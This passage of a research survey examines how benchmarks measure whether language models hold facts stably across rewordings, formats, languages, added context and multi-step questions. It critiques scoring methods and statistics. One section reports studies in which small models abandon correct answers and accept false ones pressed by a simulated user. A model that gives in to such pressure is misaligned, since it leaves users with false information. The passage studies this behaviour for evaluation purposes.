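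To check the method, three people wrote prompts for 410 facts, and three others judged GPT2-XL's replies. The rank correlation between KaRR and these judgements was 0.43 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). This agreement is moderate, but higher than the 0.32 from averaging the answer's probability over several prompts. Dong and colleagues also created false facts by replacing correct answers with common wrong ones. KaRR counted 1.9% of the false facts as known, against 16.9% of the true ones. The simple average counted none of the false facts as known, but only 7.5% of the true ones.

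Because KaRR is a ratio, it can underrate common answers and overrate rare ones. If a model gives a common answer such as "English" a 10% probability in both comparisons, KaRR cannot exceed 10, even if the model is certain of the answer to the full question. A rare answer that rises from 0.05% in both comparisons to 2% for the full question has a ratio of 40 and passes easily, although the model would hardly ever give it. KaRR also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers do not release.

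### Separating chance from the effect of wording

KaRR combines all wordings into one number, so it hides the effect of wording, just as pooling replies does. The invented figures below show the probability of a correct answer about each of three facts under four wordings, with an average of 50% for each fact.

| Fact | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Variance within wordings | Variance between wordings |
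|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The answers to fact A vary only by chance, those to fact B only with the wording, and those to fact C for both reasons. If p_j is the probability of a correct answer under wording j, p̄ is the average over J wordings, and each answer scores 1 or 0, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

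p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/J) Σ p_j(1 − p_j) + (1/J) Σ (p_j − p̄)²

The first part is the variance within wordings, which comes from sampling, and the second is the variance between wordings. For fact C, the second part is 0.10 out of 0.25, so wording accounts for 40% of the variation. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of split on closed-book questions and call the share due to paraphrasing the "prompt sensitivity ratio". They compare the meanings of the answers instead of marking them right or wrong, so a model that gives a different wrong answer to each paraphrase also counts as sensitive.

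Estimating the variance within and between wordings requires several answers to each wording. With one answer per wording, the model will often get fact A right on two wordings and wrong on two, the same result as for fact B. All the variation then appears to lie between wordings. With n answers per wording, chance still inflates the apparent variance between wordings by roughly the variance within them divided by n, and researchers can subtract this amount.

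The problem affects current benchmarks. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, padding and paraphrases to the prompts of mostly multiple-choice tests. Differences between versions of the same question made up about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the rest came from some questions being harder than others. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from chance in sampling, and they treat the share due to prompts as an upper limit. The limit should be close to the true value for Claude, which they ran at a temperature of 0.

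Chance can matter more or less than the prompt, depending on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, and repeated sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling explained 34%. The accuracy of this split also depends on the set of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring. Otherwise, the variance between prompts also includes the effects of those changes.

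In SliCK, a mixture of right and wrong greedy answers must come from differences between the prompts, because greedy decoding involves no chance. MaybeKnown facts are therefore like fact B, except that the prompts differ in their examples rather than their wording. A fact like A is HighlyKnown if the right answer leads its only rival by 51% to 49% under all ten prompts, but WeaklyKnown if it trails by the same margin, even though the model gives the right answer almost the same probability in both cases.

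### When "never correct" means rarely correct

Lucky guesses can be counted as knowledge here too, because one correct answer in 170 is enough to keep a fact out of the Unknown class. A model that guesses with a 1-in-50 chance of success will be right at least once in 160 samples 96% of the time. This may help explain why only 5% of the training questions asking which country a place is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those asking where a person was born. There are far fewer countries than birthplaces to guess from, although models may also know which country a place is in better than they know where people were born.

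The opposite error is also common. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, there is about a 20% chance (0.99¹⁶⁰) that 160 independent samples will contain no correct answer and the fact will look Unknown. With only eight samples, the chance is more than 90%. A benchmark would need 299 samples to reduce it to 5%.

SliCK's sampling settings make unlikely answers appear even less often. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each token and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a one-token answer has a probability of 10% and the only alternative has 90%, the answer appears in about 1.2% of samples, and there is a 14% chance that it appears in none of 160 samples. SliCK also samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so an answer that starts with a less likely token can never appear.

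The 20% figure assumes that the samples are independent, which fails when success depends on the prompt. Suppose one prompt in a hundred always draws out the fact and the others never do. The model is still right 1% of the time on average, but 16 samples from the same prompt provide no more information than one. Ten random prompts will miss the fact 90% of the time, however many times each is sampled. Sampling 160 different prompts once each would bring the risk of missing the fact back to 20%, but researchers could then no longer separate chance from the effect of the prompt.

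## Which changes of prompt stable knowledge must survive

A model may name Oasis for every English wording of the Boardwalk question, yet name another band when the question is in Polish or when a user insists that the answer is The Stone Roses. Whether the fact counts as stable depends on which of these changes a benchmark includes. None of them alters the correct answer, so the resulting prompts could all count as equivalent. But the changes also require the model to do different additional things, such as read a second language, follow a format or disagree with a user, and a model can fail at these even if it has learned the fact.

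### Rephrasing

Rephrasing is the prompt change that demands the least of a model beyond knowing the fact. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel to test whether a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of one statement. They started with LAMA's single template for each relation and added paraphrases from an automatic collection, Wikipedia sentences and their own writing. ParaRel has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. The templates for a television series' original network include "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", each followed by a blank. The models could fill the blank only with answers that occur for that relation in the data, which made the task easier.

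A fact's consistency is the share of template pairs that produce the same answer, and n templates form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a model answers Oasis to seven wordings of the Boardwalk question and The Stone Roses to an eighth. Then 21 of the 28 pairs agree, so consistency is 75%. It would also be 75% if the two answers were swapped, because the measure doesn't depend on which answer is right. Elazar and colleagues therefore reported accuracy separately, along with the share of facts that a model got right on every template. They measured consistency only for the 31 relations with a single correct answer, since a question such as which country borders Greece has several.

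| Model | Accuracy on LAMA's template | Consistency | Right on every template | Right on at least one template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% | 23.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% | 56.2% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% | 65.7% |

The baseline in the first row gives the same answer for every subject, such as the same birthplace for every person. Its answers are perfectly consistent, but more than three-quarters of them are wrong. Real models can also be consistently wrong about particular facts. BERT-large gave Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under all three templates that Elazar and colleagues printed, although the correct answer, Yahoo, is in the product's name.

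Training a model only for consistency can also lower its accuracy, and could lead it to give the same wrong answer to more paraphrases. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to produce similar probabilities for paraphrases of the same statement. When they combined this with the usual training on predicting missing words, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they left out the usual training, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

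The last two columns of the table give an early version of the three-way split. On these templates, about 30% of the facts were stable for BERT-large, 34% were absent and 36% were phrasing-sensitive. Models have since improved greatly, but Faghih and colleagues found that many individual answers still changed with the wording in models from 2023 to 2025, even where overall accuracy hardly changed.

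If two prompts ask the same thing, failing on only one of them shows a weakness in how the model recalls the fact, because only the wording has changed. It is hard to make sure that they do ask the same thing. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. Although Madagascar is wrong, "native to" suits a country at least as well as a city, so the two templates are not perfect paraphrases.

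Paraphrases now usually come from a language model and need the same scrutiny. Faghih and colleagues had people judge about 1,250 pairs of questions, and agreement that the two asked exactly the same thing ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. A few bad paraphrases can distort the results when failures are rare. If 4% of paraphrases ask something else and a model fails on 10% of all paraphrases, those 4% could account for up to two-fifths of the failures.

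### Answer format

A change of format keeps the question but changes the form of the reply, such as from a sentence to a single name, a structured data record or a choice among four options. Failures after such a change often come from the grading or from the model's handling of instructions. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) reports both kinds, though its main experiment concerns pressure from users. In one test, the small open-weight model R1-Distill-Qwen 7B failed eight questions under a grader that accepted only a short value, but three of the replies contained the right answer (Tyra Banks, Ulugh Beg and Venus) in a full sentence. In another test, a strict record format with a limit of 32 tokens led to malformed replies and changed which questions the models appeared to know.

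Stable knowledge must also survive changes in the order of multiple-choice options. Dutta and colleagues tested R1-0528-Qwen3 8B on 18 facts, keeping the four options for each fact the same but moving each option through all four positions. The model picked the right answer for 2 facts when it came first and for 13 when it came last. Llama 3.2 3B went from 4 to 11 out of 24, while Qwen 3.5 4B stayed between 14 and 16 out of 24. The models had all accepted a false answer to these questions earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary tests, but only the order of the options changed between positions.

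If a model fails a question in a restricted format but gets it right when it can answer freely, the failure is poor evidence that it doesn't know the fact. Success in a new format can also mislead. A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, so picking it is easier than producing it.

### Irrelevant context

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) preceded the question with an on-topic sentence that neither helped nor hindered the answer. For a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, the added sentence was "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." They sampled 30 replies to the plain question and 30 to versions with an added sentence. Their stability score, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), is 1 when the two sets of replies have the same distribution and falls towards 0 as the distributions diverge.

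The score doesn't use the correct answer, but it helps predict whether the model is right. Across 16 models on SimpleQA Verified, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one 82% of the time (an AUROC of 0.823), where chance would be 50%. Agreement among repeated samples of the plain question had an AUROC of 0.792, agreement across paraphrases 0.773, and the models' self-reported confidence 0.490, which is no better than chance. The extra sentence improves the prediction somewhat, but repeated sampling alone provides most of the predictive power.

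The same score reached only 0.597 on school statistics questions, partly because models kept choosing the same wrong answers. Wu and colleagues sort questions by accuracy and stability into "mastered" (right and stable), "brittle" (right but unstable), "biased" (wrong but stable) and "unlearned" (wrong and unstable). Most SimpleQA questions were unlearned. These labels describe questions more than any one model's knowledge, because Wu and colleagues averaged each question's results over all 16 models and split the groups at the medians. A question that half the models reliably know and the other half don't know at all can score near the middle.

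The formal score also measures how much a model's answers change, which is not quite the same as how certain the model is. A model that guesses evenly among ten Manchester bands both with and without the added sentence should score 1, because its distribution of answers stays the same. With only 30 samples in each set, though, chance differences would lower the measured score.

Adding a short neutral sentence to the prompt gives the model no new information or task, so a changed answer usually suggests that the model knows the fact only weakly. The right answer was probably only slightly more likely than the alternatives, as with the facts that Kaplan and colleagues saw models lose in fine-tuning. Adding a long document or asking for a whole biography also requires the model to find the question in the surrounding text or handle several tasks at once, and it may fail at that instead.

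### Language

By the same standard, a correct translation is as valid a paraphrase as an English rewording. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) extended ParaRel to 45 other languages by automatic translation, and people reviewed the translations for 11 of these. It reported that inconsistency, already serious in English, was "a much bigger problem for other languages". *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several more recent model families still gave far fewer correct answers in other languages than in the original English.

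Such a failure may occur because the model handles the language poorly, does not recognise a name in another script, or was given a wrong translation. It may also be a real weakness of recall, if the model learned the fact from English text in a form that a question in Polish does not bring out. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask easier questions of the same form in the same language. If a model correctly answers questions in Polish about where famous bands played their first gigs but misses the one whose answer is the Boardwalk, poor Polish is an unlikely explanation.

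Another precaution is to test only facts the model demonstrably has. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does this in a benchmark that tests facts about plants, animals and landmarks with photographs and in translation. A fact was included only if four model families all answered it correctly under two text prompts, and 21,355 of 205,194 candidates passed. This selection makes later failures hard to attribute to absent knowledge, but it also leaves out less widely known facts, which may well be the least stable.

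### Stability inside the model

An answer can stay the same while the computation behind it changes, so Shi and colleagues looked at the model's internal states as well as its replies. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, appeared in October 2026 with 4,411 items, of which 2,592 are facts and 1,819 are mathematics problems. Each item comes with its original question and with versions that vary the phrasing, the format, the surrounding context or the language, for a total of 76,766 queries. Twenty people screened the queries, each working on a separate part. Shi and colleagues measured the stability of each item in four steps:

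1. Record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, when it has read the last token of the question and has not yet begun its answer. Average these states over all the queries of one kind, such as all the paraphrases.
2. Remove the shift that all items share under that kind of change. A question in another language, for example, may move every state in a similar way, whatever the fact.
3. Measure how far the remaining state lies from the state for the original question, and divide by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. Call the result d.
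4. Take the median of d over the kinds of change, average it over the last quarter of the model's layers, and turn it into a score of 1/(1 + d).

A score of 1 means the state did not move, and 0.5 means it moved by the usual distance between two facts. The second step matters a lot because shared shifts made up 93% to 96% of the squared movement.

Shi and colleagues then took the items that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They computed stability from three of the four kinds of change and tested accuracy on the fourth, holding out each kind in turn. Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model with about 7 billion parameters, was more accurate under the held-out changes on items with stable states (83.8%) than on items with unstable ones (66.3%).

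This link is a correlation. Frequent mentions of a fact in the training text could separately make its state more stable and its answer more reliable. The measure also adds little to predictions based on the outputs alone. When Shi and colleagues tried to predict which answers would fail, output features alone gave an AUROC of 0.715 for the 7B model. Adding this score and a related one, which tracks whether facts keep their distances from each other, raised it to 0.733.

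One experiment intervened in the model by replacing its state on a changed query with its state on the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87% of the time, against 7% when the state came from a different fact of the same relation. Late states clearly carry information about the specific answer. But a state so close to the output may already contain the answer the model is about to give, so copying the state may just copy the answer. The experiment doesn't show that making states more stable would make a model more accurate.

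Stability did not rise steadily with size across the 16 models. From 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5's average accuracy rose from 78.4% to 81.1% while its stability score fell from 0.545 to 0.480. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern between 13 and 32 billion, but in the Llama family stability rose with each increase in size. A stable answer can also be wrong. On the mathematics problems, the smallest Gemma 3 model had a stability score of 0.684 and an accuracy of 2.2%, while Qwen2.5-32B had a stability score of 0.565 and an accuracy of 75.6%.

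### Breaking a question into steps

Some questions combine several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 1,433 such questions to nine models in three ways. They asked the question directly, listed all its sub-questions in one prompt, or asked the sub-questions one at a time in separate prompts. They checked every list by hand to make sure that correct answers to the sub-questions would lead to the correct answer to the original question.

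Smaller models gained a lot from the steps. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on Bamboogle, one of the six question sets, rose from 31.7% to 58.5% when the prompt included the list. GPT-5.1, a leading model in late 2025, barely gained and sometimes lost. Its accuracy on the MuSiQue set was 53.9% when it answered directly and 7.8 points lower when it answered the sub-questions separately.

When the steps help, the model probably knew the separate facts but failed to combine them, which is a weakness of reasoning. When the steps hurt, Madhwal and colleagues suspect that the direct answer came from a shortcut. The model may link the question to the answer without knowing the facts in between, or it may get one step wrong and carry the error forward. In both cases the stepwise version tests facts that the direct one does not strictly require. It is a demanding test of whether a model's knowledge is coherent,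 which is closer to Sartwell's account of knowledge than to stability across wordings. A model can fail it on one fact while still knowing another.

Agreement between the direct and stepwise answers also carries information about accuracy. Madhwal and colleagues define a "reliability multiplier" as the number of correct direct answers that match the stepwise answer, divided by the number of correct direct answers that do not. On the Mintaka set it was 50.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 for Mistral 7B. A value of 50.2 means that about 98% of the correct direct answers matched the stepwise answer. Wrong answers do not enter the ratio, so a model that always agreed with itself would have an infinite multiplier however often it was wrong. The multiplier therefore does not show what share of the consistent answers were correct.

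Their test of error detection does include the wrong answers. They treated any disagreement between the direct answer and the answer from the listed sub-questions as a sign of error. Across the six sets, this method had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 0.71 to 0.91 for Llama-3.3-70B. On CRAG, where GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, asking the model whether it was sure detected errors better (an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.67), and combining the two methods worked best (0.81).

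When the two answers disagree, both can be wrong. This happened in 67% of the disagreements that Madhwal and colleagues examined for the strongest models. A benchmark that treated every disagreement as a sign of hidden knowledge would therefore misclassify most of these. When both answers are wrong, they look more like the inconsistent guesses of a model that lacks the fact than like phrasing-sensitive knowledge.

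### Pressure from a user who disagrees

Pressure from a user affects the answers more than any of the other changes and is the hardest to interpret. Dutta and colleagues measured it in November 2026 with a procedure they call Knowledge Answer Divergence. They put 1,500 factual questions to eight small models and kept, for each model, the questions it answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then pressed a plausible false answer over up to four turns, first contradicting the model, then asserting the false answer confidently, repeating it and finally appealing to an authority. The user stopped as soon as the model explicitly accepted the false answer, which happened in 52% to 96% of cases. Dutta and colleagues then asked for the answer again, in the same conversation and in a new one. The table shows the results for six of the eight models.

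| Model | Questions right in both wordings | Accepted the false answer | Then right in the same conversation | Then right in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
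| R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 174 | 51.7% | 83.3% | 91.1% |

In a new conversation, the eight models gave the right answer again in 78.5% to 97.5% of cases, so the knowledge had not been lost. Most of the models in the table also returned to the right answer within the same conversation when asked again, having conceded the point for only one turn. The two Llama models seldom gave the right answer straight away. After five neutral exchanges in the same conversation, the 1B model answered a reworded question correctly in 50.5% of cases and the 3B model in 39.3%. A model that fails to return to the right answer has not necessarily kept the false one. In a separate set of 126 such cases across five models, 68 replies in the same conversation were right, 36 hedged or declined to answer, and only 20 still endorsed the false answer.

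The prompt for the new conversation also told the models to answer from their own knowledge, so the reset changed more than the history. Dutta and colleagues therefore edited the history while keeping the final question fixed, using 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had given in. The model answered correctly in 16 cases with the full history and in 42 when the history contained only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The history clearly suppressed the correct answer in this model, but the same comparison showed no reliable difference for the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested.

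How often a model gives in depends heavily on the script. Two of the researchers wrote twelve other single messages of disagreement, and the models gave in to these less often than to the standard contradiction, by an average of 13 to 29 percentage points depending on the model. The range of 52% to 96% therefore applies to one script of insistent disagreement and eight small models. Dutta and colleagues also tested six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In the 87 cases where one of these accepted the false answer, it returned to the correct one 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one, so starting a new conversation did not generally help.

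Abandoning a correct answer under pressure should arguably count against a model's knowledge, because a user who doubts the answer and talks the model out of it ends up with a false one, whatever the parameters store. Resistance may also partly reflect how firmly the fact is stored. On 78 questions that three sizes of Qwen 3.5 all initially answered correctly, the 9B model abandoned the correct answer 45 percentage points less often than the 2B model. Correct answers to two wordings are also weak evidence of stability. Dutta and colleagues asked again, without pressure, about 115 of the facts that models had abandoned under pressure. The models answered correctly 108 times with the original question and 101 times with a third wording.

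But models that answer more questions correctly are not reliably better at resisting pressure. Llama 3.2 3B initially answered more questions correctly than any of the other seven models, then gave in on nearly all of them. Pressure also differs from the other changes because it adds a rival answer to the prompt, along with a person who vouches for it. Users are sometimes correct, so giving way can be the right response. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy that, whenever a model reversed its answer, ignored the conversation and asked the question again in two wordings. The policy removed the false answers that had persisted, 2 out of 200, but it also reduced the number of genuine corrections that the models accepted from 163 out of 200 to none.

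Benchmarks should therefore score yielding separately. It should count against knowledge only when the model also fails to give the fact in a new conversation, and does so more often than it would without any pressure. In these tests, the models mainly lacked a way to judge what they were told. After accepting a false answer, they returned to the right one in 108 of 115 cases when the user gave a true correction without support. When the user instead repeated a false claim next to a verified passage that contradicted it, they gave the right answer in only 24.

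## How much knowledge really depends on phrasing

Researchers disagree about how much the wording of a prompt matters. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 found that small changes to a prompt could change a model's score substantially, while others attributed much of that change to faulty grading. Both sides have mostly compared scores on whole benchmarks, which can stay the same even when a model's answers about individual facts change.

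### Studies that found large effects

The largest of the early studies, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), varied task instructions and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, including small language exercises such as writing a word without the letter "l". For 25 of the tasks, the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 200 versions of the instructions and removed the faulty ones by hand. The choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of these tasks. On 15, at least one pair of instructions produced roughly opposite rankings of the models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

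These results are a good reason not to rank 2023 models using a single instruction. They are weaker evidence about stored facts, because a model that misunderstands an instruction will fail even if it knows the answer. On the 29 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, Mizrahi and colleagues also accepted only exact text matches, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong.

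Two indices from 2024 express sensitivity as a single number. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure how much the probability of a reply changes when an equivalent prompt replaces the one that produced it. For N equivalent prompts x₁ to x_N, with replies y₁ to y_N, the index is:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) |log (P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ))|

Lⱼ is the number of tokens in reply yⱼ. The index does not depend on whether the replies are correct. Suppose a model answers two wordings of the Boardwalk question with the single token "Oasis", at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With natural logarithms, ψ is 0.41, although greedy decoding gives the right answer both times. A model that gave the same wrong band with equal probability under both wordings would score 0.

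Chatterjee and colleagues gave eight small open models 20 misspelt versions, 20 layouts and 20 paraphrases of each prompt. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, layout mattered most on multiple-choice questions (1.05, against 0.13 for paraphrases), while paraphrasing mattered most on open-ended requests (0.41, against 0.15 for layout). Most of the other models showed the same pattern. The high figure for layout may partly reflect the form of the replies. If one layout leads a model to write "C" and another "Option C", the probabilities can differ greatly even though the choice is the same.

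*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts changes in correctness instead. A question's PromptSensiScore is the share of prompt pairs in which one reply is right and the other wrong, and a benchmark's score is the average over its questions. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs, so a question that the model misses under one prompt scores 11/66 (0.17), and a question it misses under six scores the maximum, 36/66 (0.55).

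Zhuo and colleagues consider a model robust if its average score is below 0.1. But an average of 0.1 could mean that 60% of the questions each had one odd result out of twelve, or that 18% had evenly split results, with no variation in the rest. So the score doesn't determine how many facts are phrasing-sensitive. More accurate models don't necessarily have lower scores, either. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4o was right more often than Llama 3 70B but scored 0.15, compared with 0.07 for Llama. Within a benchmark, models tended to be less confident on the sensitive questions, which fits the earlier finding that a narrow lead for the right answer is easily lost.

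Unlike these three studies, *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on rewording questions about facts. Its dataset, PromptSET, contains 11,469 trivia and multi-step questions, each with nine machine-written rewordings. Razavi and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo, on all ten versions. The number of versions answered correctly for each question was spread fairly evenly between one and ten. A model that got the original right usually got many of the rewordings right too, but when it got the original wrong, it typically succeeded on only one version.

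Some of the rewordings ask for something different from the original question, so this result may overstate how much knowledge depends on phrasing. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and Llama 3.1 correctly answers Khartoum. The rewording asks for the "geographical location" instead of the city, and the model gives the vague reply "Sudan's confluence".

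*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when questions from ARC, a multiple-choice school science benchmark, were reworded. Some answers changed from wrong to right, but more changed from right to wrong. Accuracy may have fallen because the models had seen the original questions in training or because the paraphrases were less clear, and the drop alone isn't enough to tell which.

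### When grading causes the variation

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each, and compared the usual automatic scoring with grading by another language model. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 with the usual scoring and 0.005 with the model as grader. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the second case, which must be a mistake, because 12 values with that standard deviation can be at most about 0.025 apart.)

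The usual scoring on this benchmark compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options and takes the highest as its choice, without using the model's written reply. This can go wrong if the template calls for a sentence such as "I have chosen option C". The model is then about to write "I", and the small probabilities it gives to the letters at that point may have little to do with the option it would name. Under the worst template, Gemma's accuracy was 0.25, the level expected from guessing among four options.

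Better grading also made the rankings more consistent. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order. The grader doesn't have to be a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions produced results about as stable as the model grader's. Stability also improved for an older model, Llama 2 7B (2023), whose standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.018.

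Other results also suggest that scoring and format contribute to the variation. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* applied its method of scoring each option by its most probable wording to four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters. This brought their English and Spanish scores closer together, usually by lowering the higher score and raising the lower. Chatterjee and colleagues found that adding one solved example to the prompt cut Mistral 7B's sensitivity to layout from 1.22 to 0.20. An example shows the model what form of answer to give, so this drop would be expected if format caused much of the variation.

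Hua and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover every earlier result. Zhuo and colleagues had already used a language model to help read the answers on MATH, and all their models still showed some sensitivity. The POSIX index involves no grading, so the explanation doesn't cover its results either.

The templates also don't test the central question about factual knowledge, which is whether a model gives the same answer when someone asks for a fact in different words. For multiple-choice questions, the templates changed the instructions, the option labels and the requested form of reply. For SimpleQA, they put a different sentence in front of the question, such as one telling the model to "channel your inner detective", and left the question unchanged. The results therefore show only that models tolerate changes of instruction and format. SimpleQA also had no established automatic scoring to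 compare with the model grader, so the large drop in variation comes from other benchmarks.

### A direct test of two phrasings

WikiProfile, the benchmark with ten questions per fact, does reword the question. Calderon and colleagues wrote one version close to the Wikipedia text that contains the fact and another in everyday language. For a fact about the band Love and Money, the first version mentions "three former members of Friends Again" and the second "the three guys from Friends Again". Both ask which bassist formed the band with them, and the answer is Bobby Paterson.

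Calderon and colleagues sampled eight replies to each question and counted the question as a success if more than half of the gradable replies were right. They then compared the two phrasings for 13 models, each with and without thinking, on four kinds of question (forward and reversed, each in open and multiple-choice form), for a total of 104 comparisons. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant differences and concluded that phrasing did not distort their measurements.

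The result matters because the models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than any that Hua and colleagues tested. But small differences could be missed because the correction for 104 comparisons is strict. At 80% accuracy on 2,150 facts, a difference would have to be about four or five percentage points to be significant. The two phrasings also keep the same names and most of the same details, so they test only mild rewording.

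A more basic problem is that the test compares how often each phrasing succeeds, and two phrasings can succeed equally often on different facts.

### Why equal accuracy does not settle the matter

Suppose researchers ask a model about 1,000 facts using two wordings of each question and get these results:

| | Right under wording 2 | Wrong under wording 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under wording 1 | 700 | 100 | 800 |
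| Wrong under wording 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The model's accuracy is 80% under both wordings, so comparing the scores shows no difference. But the model gets 200 of the 1,000 facts right under only one wording, so 20% of the facts are phrasing-sensitive. On these two wordings, 70% are stable and 10% look absent.

Accuracy scores under two wordings aren't enough to determine how many facts are phrasing-sensitive. Suppose a model scores 80% on the same 1,000 facts under each wording. If it gets the same 800 right both times, no fact is sensitive. If it misses a different 200 under each wording, 400 facts, or 40%, are sensitive.

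If b is the number of facts right only under the first wording, c the number right only under the second, and N the total, then:

- Difference in accuracy = (b − c)/N
- Share of phrasing-sensitive facts = (b + c)/N

Losses and gains cancel in the first formula but add up in the second. Pairing the results for each fact is necessary but not enough, because McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired results, tests only whether b and c differ. Here both are 100, so it would detect no difference. Researchers need to report the number of disagreements itself. With more than two wordings, they can average that number over all pairs of wordings, as the PromptSensiScore does.

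Even this count needs a baseline, because sampling alone can change a result. A model might get a fact right half the time under either phrasing. With eight replies to each and WikiProfile's rule that more than half must be correct, the two phrasings would produce different results 46% of the time by chance. Researchers can estimate this effect by running the same wording twice. If 60 of the 1,000 facts changed between those runs and 200 changed between wordings, the difference of 140 would be a rough estimate of the effect of phrasing. Greedy decoding removes most of this random variation.

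Calderon and colleagues report how often models fail only on the forward version of a question, only on the reversed version, or on both. They give no such count for phrasing, so their finding of no significant difference is compatible with many phrasing-sensitive facts or with very few.

### Counting the changes question by question

To check the model that graded answers, Hua and colleagues drew 50 questions from each benchmark, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates and had three people mark them. The table shows how often a question had the same result, right or wrong, under every template.

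| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates | Questions that changed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 7 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 10 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 16 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 17 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 24 |

Almost half of the results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, changed at least once. This makes it hard to accept Hua and colleagues' reading of these figures as evidence that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma's answers to 14% of the sampled questions changed between right and wrong, but its accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the templates because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

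The GPQA-Diamond figures may overstate how much knowledge depends on phrasing, because twelve templates give the result on each question many chances to change. Hua and colleagues report a Fleiss' κ of 0.67, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. That value implies that any two templates disagreed on at most about 16% of the questions on average. Because each question has four options, some of the changes are probably lucky guesses rather than knowledge that only some prompts bring out.

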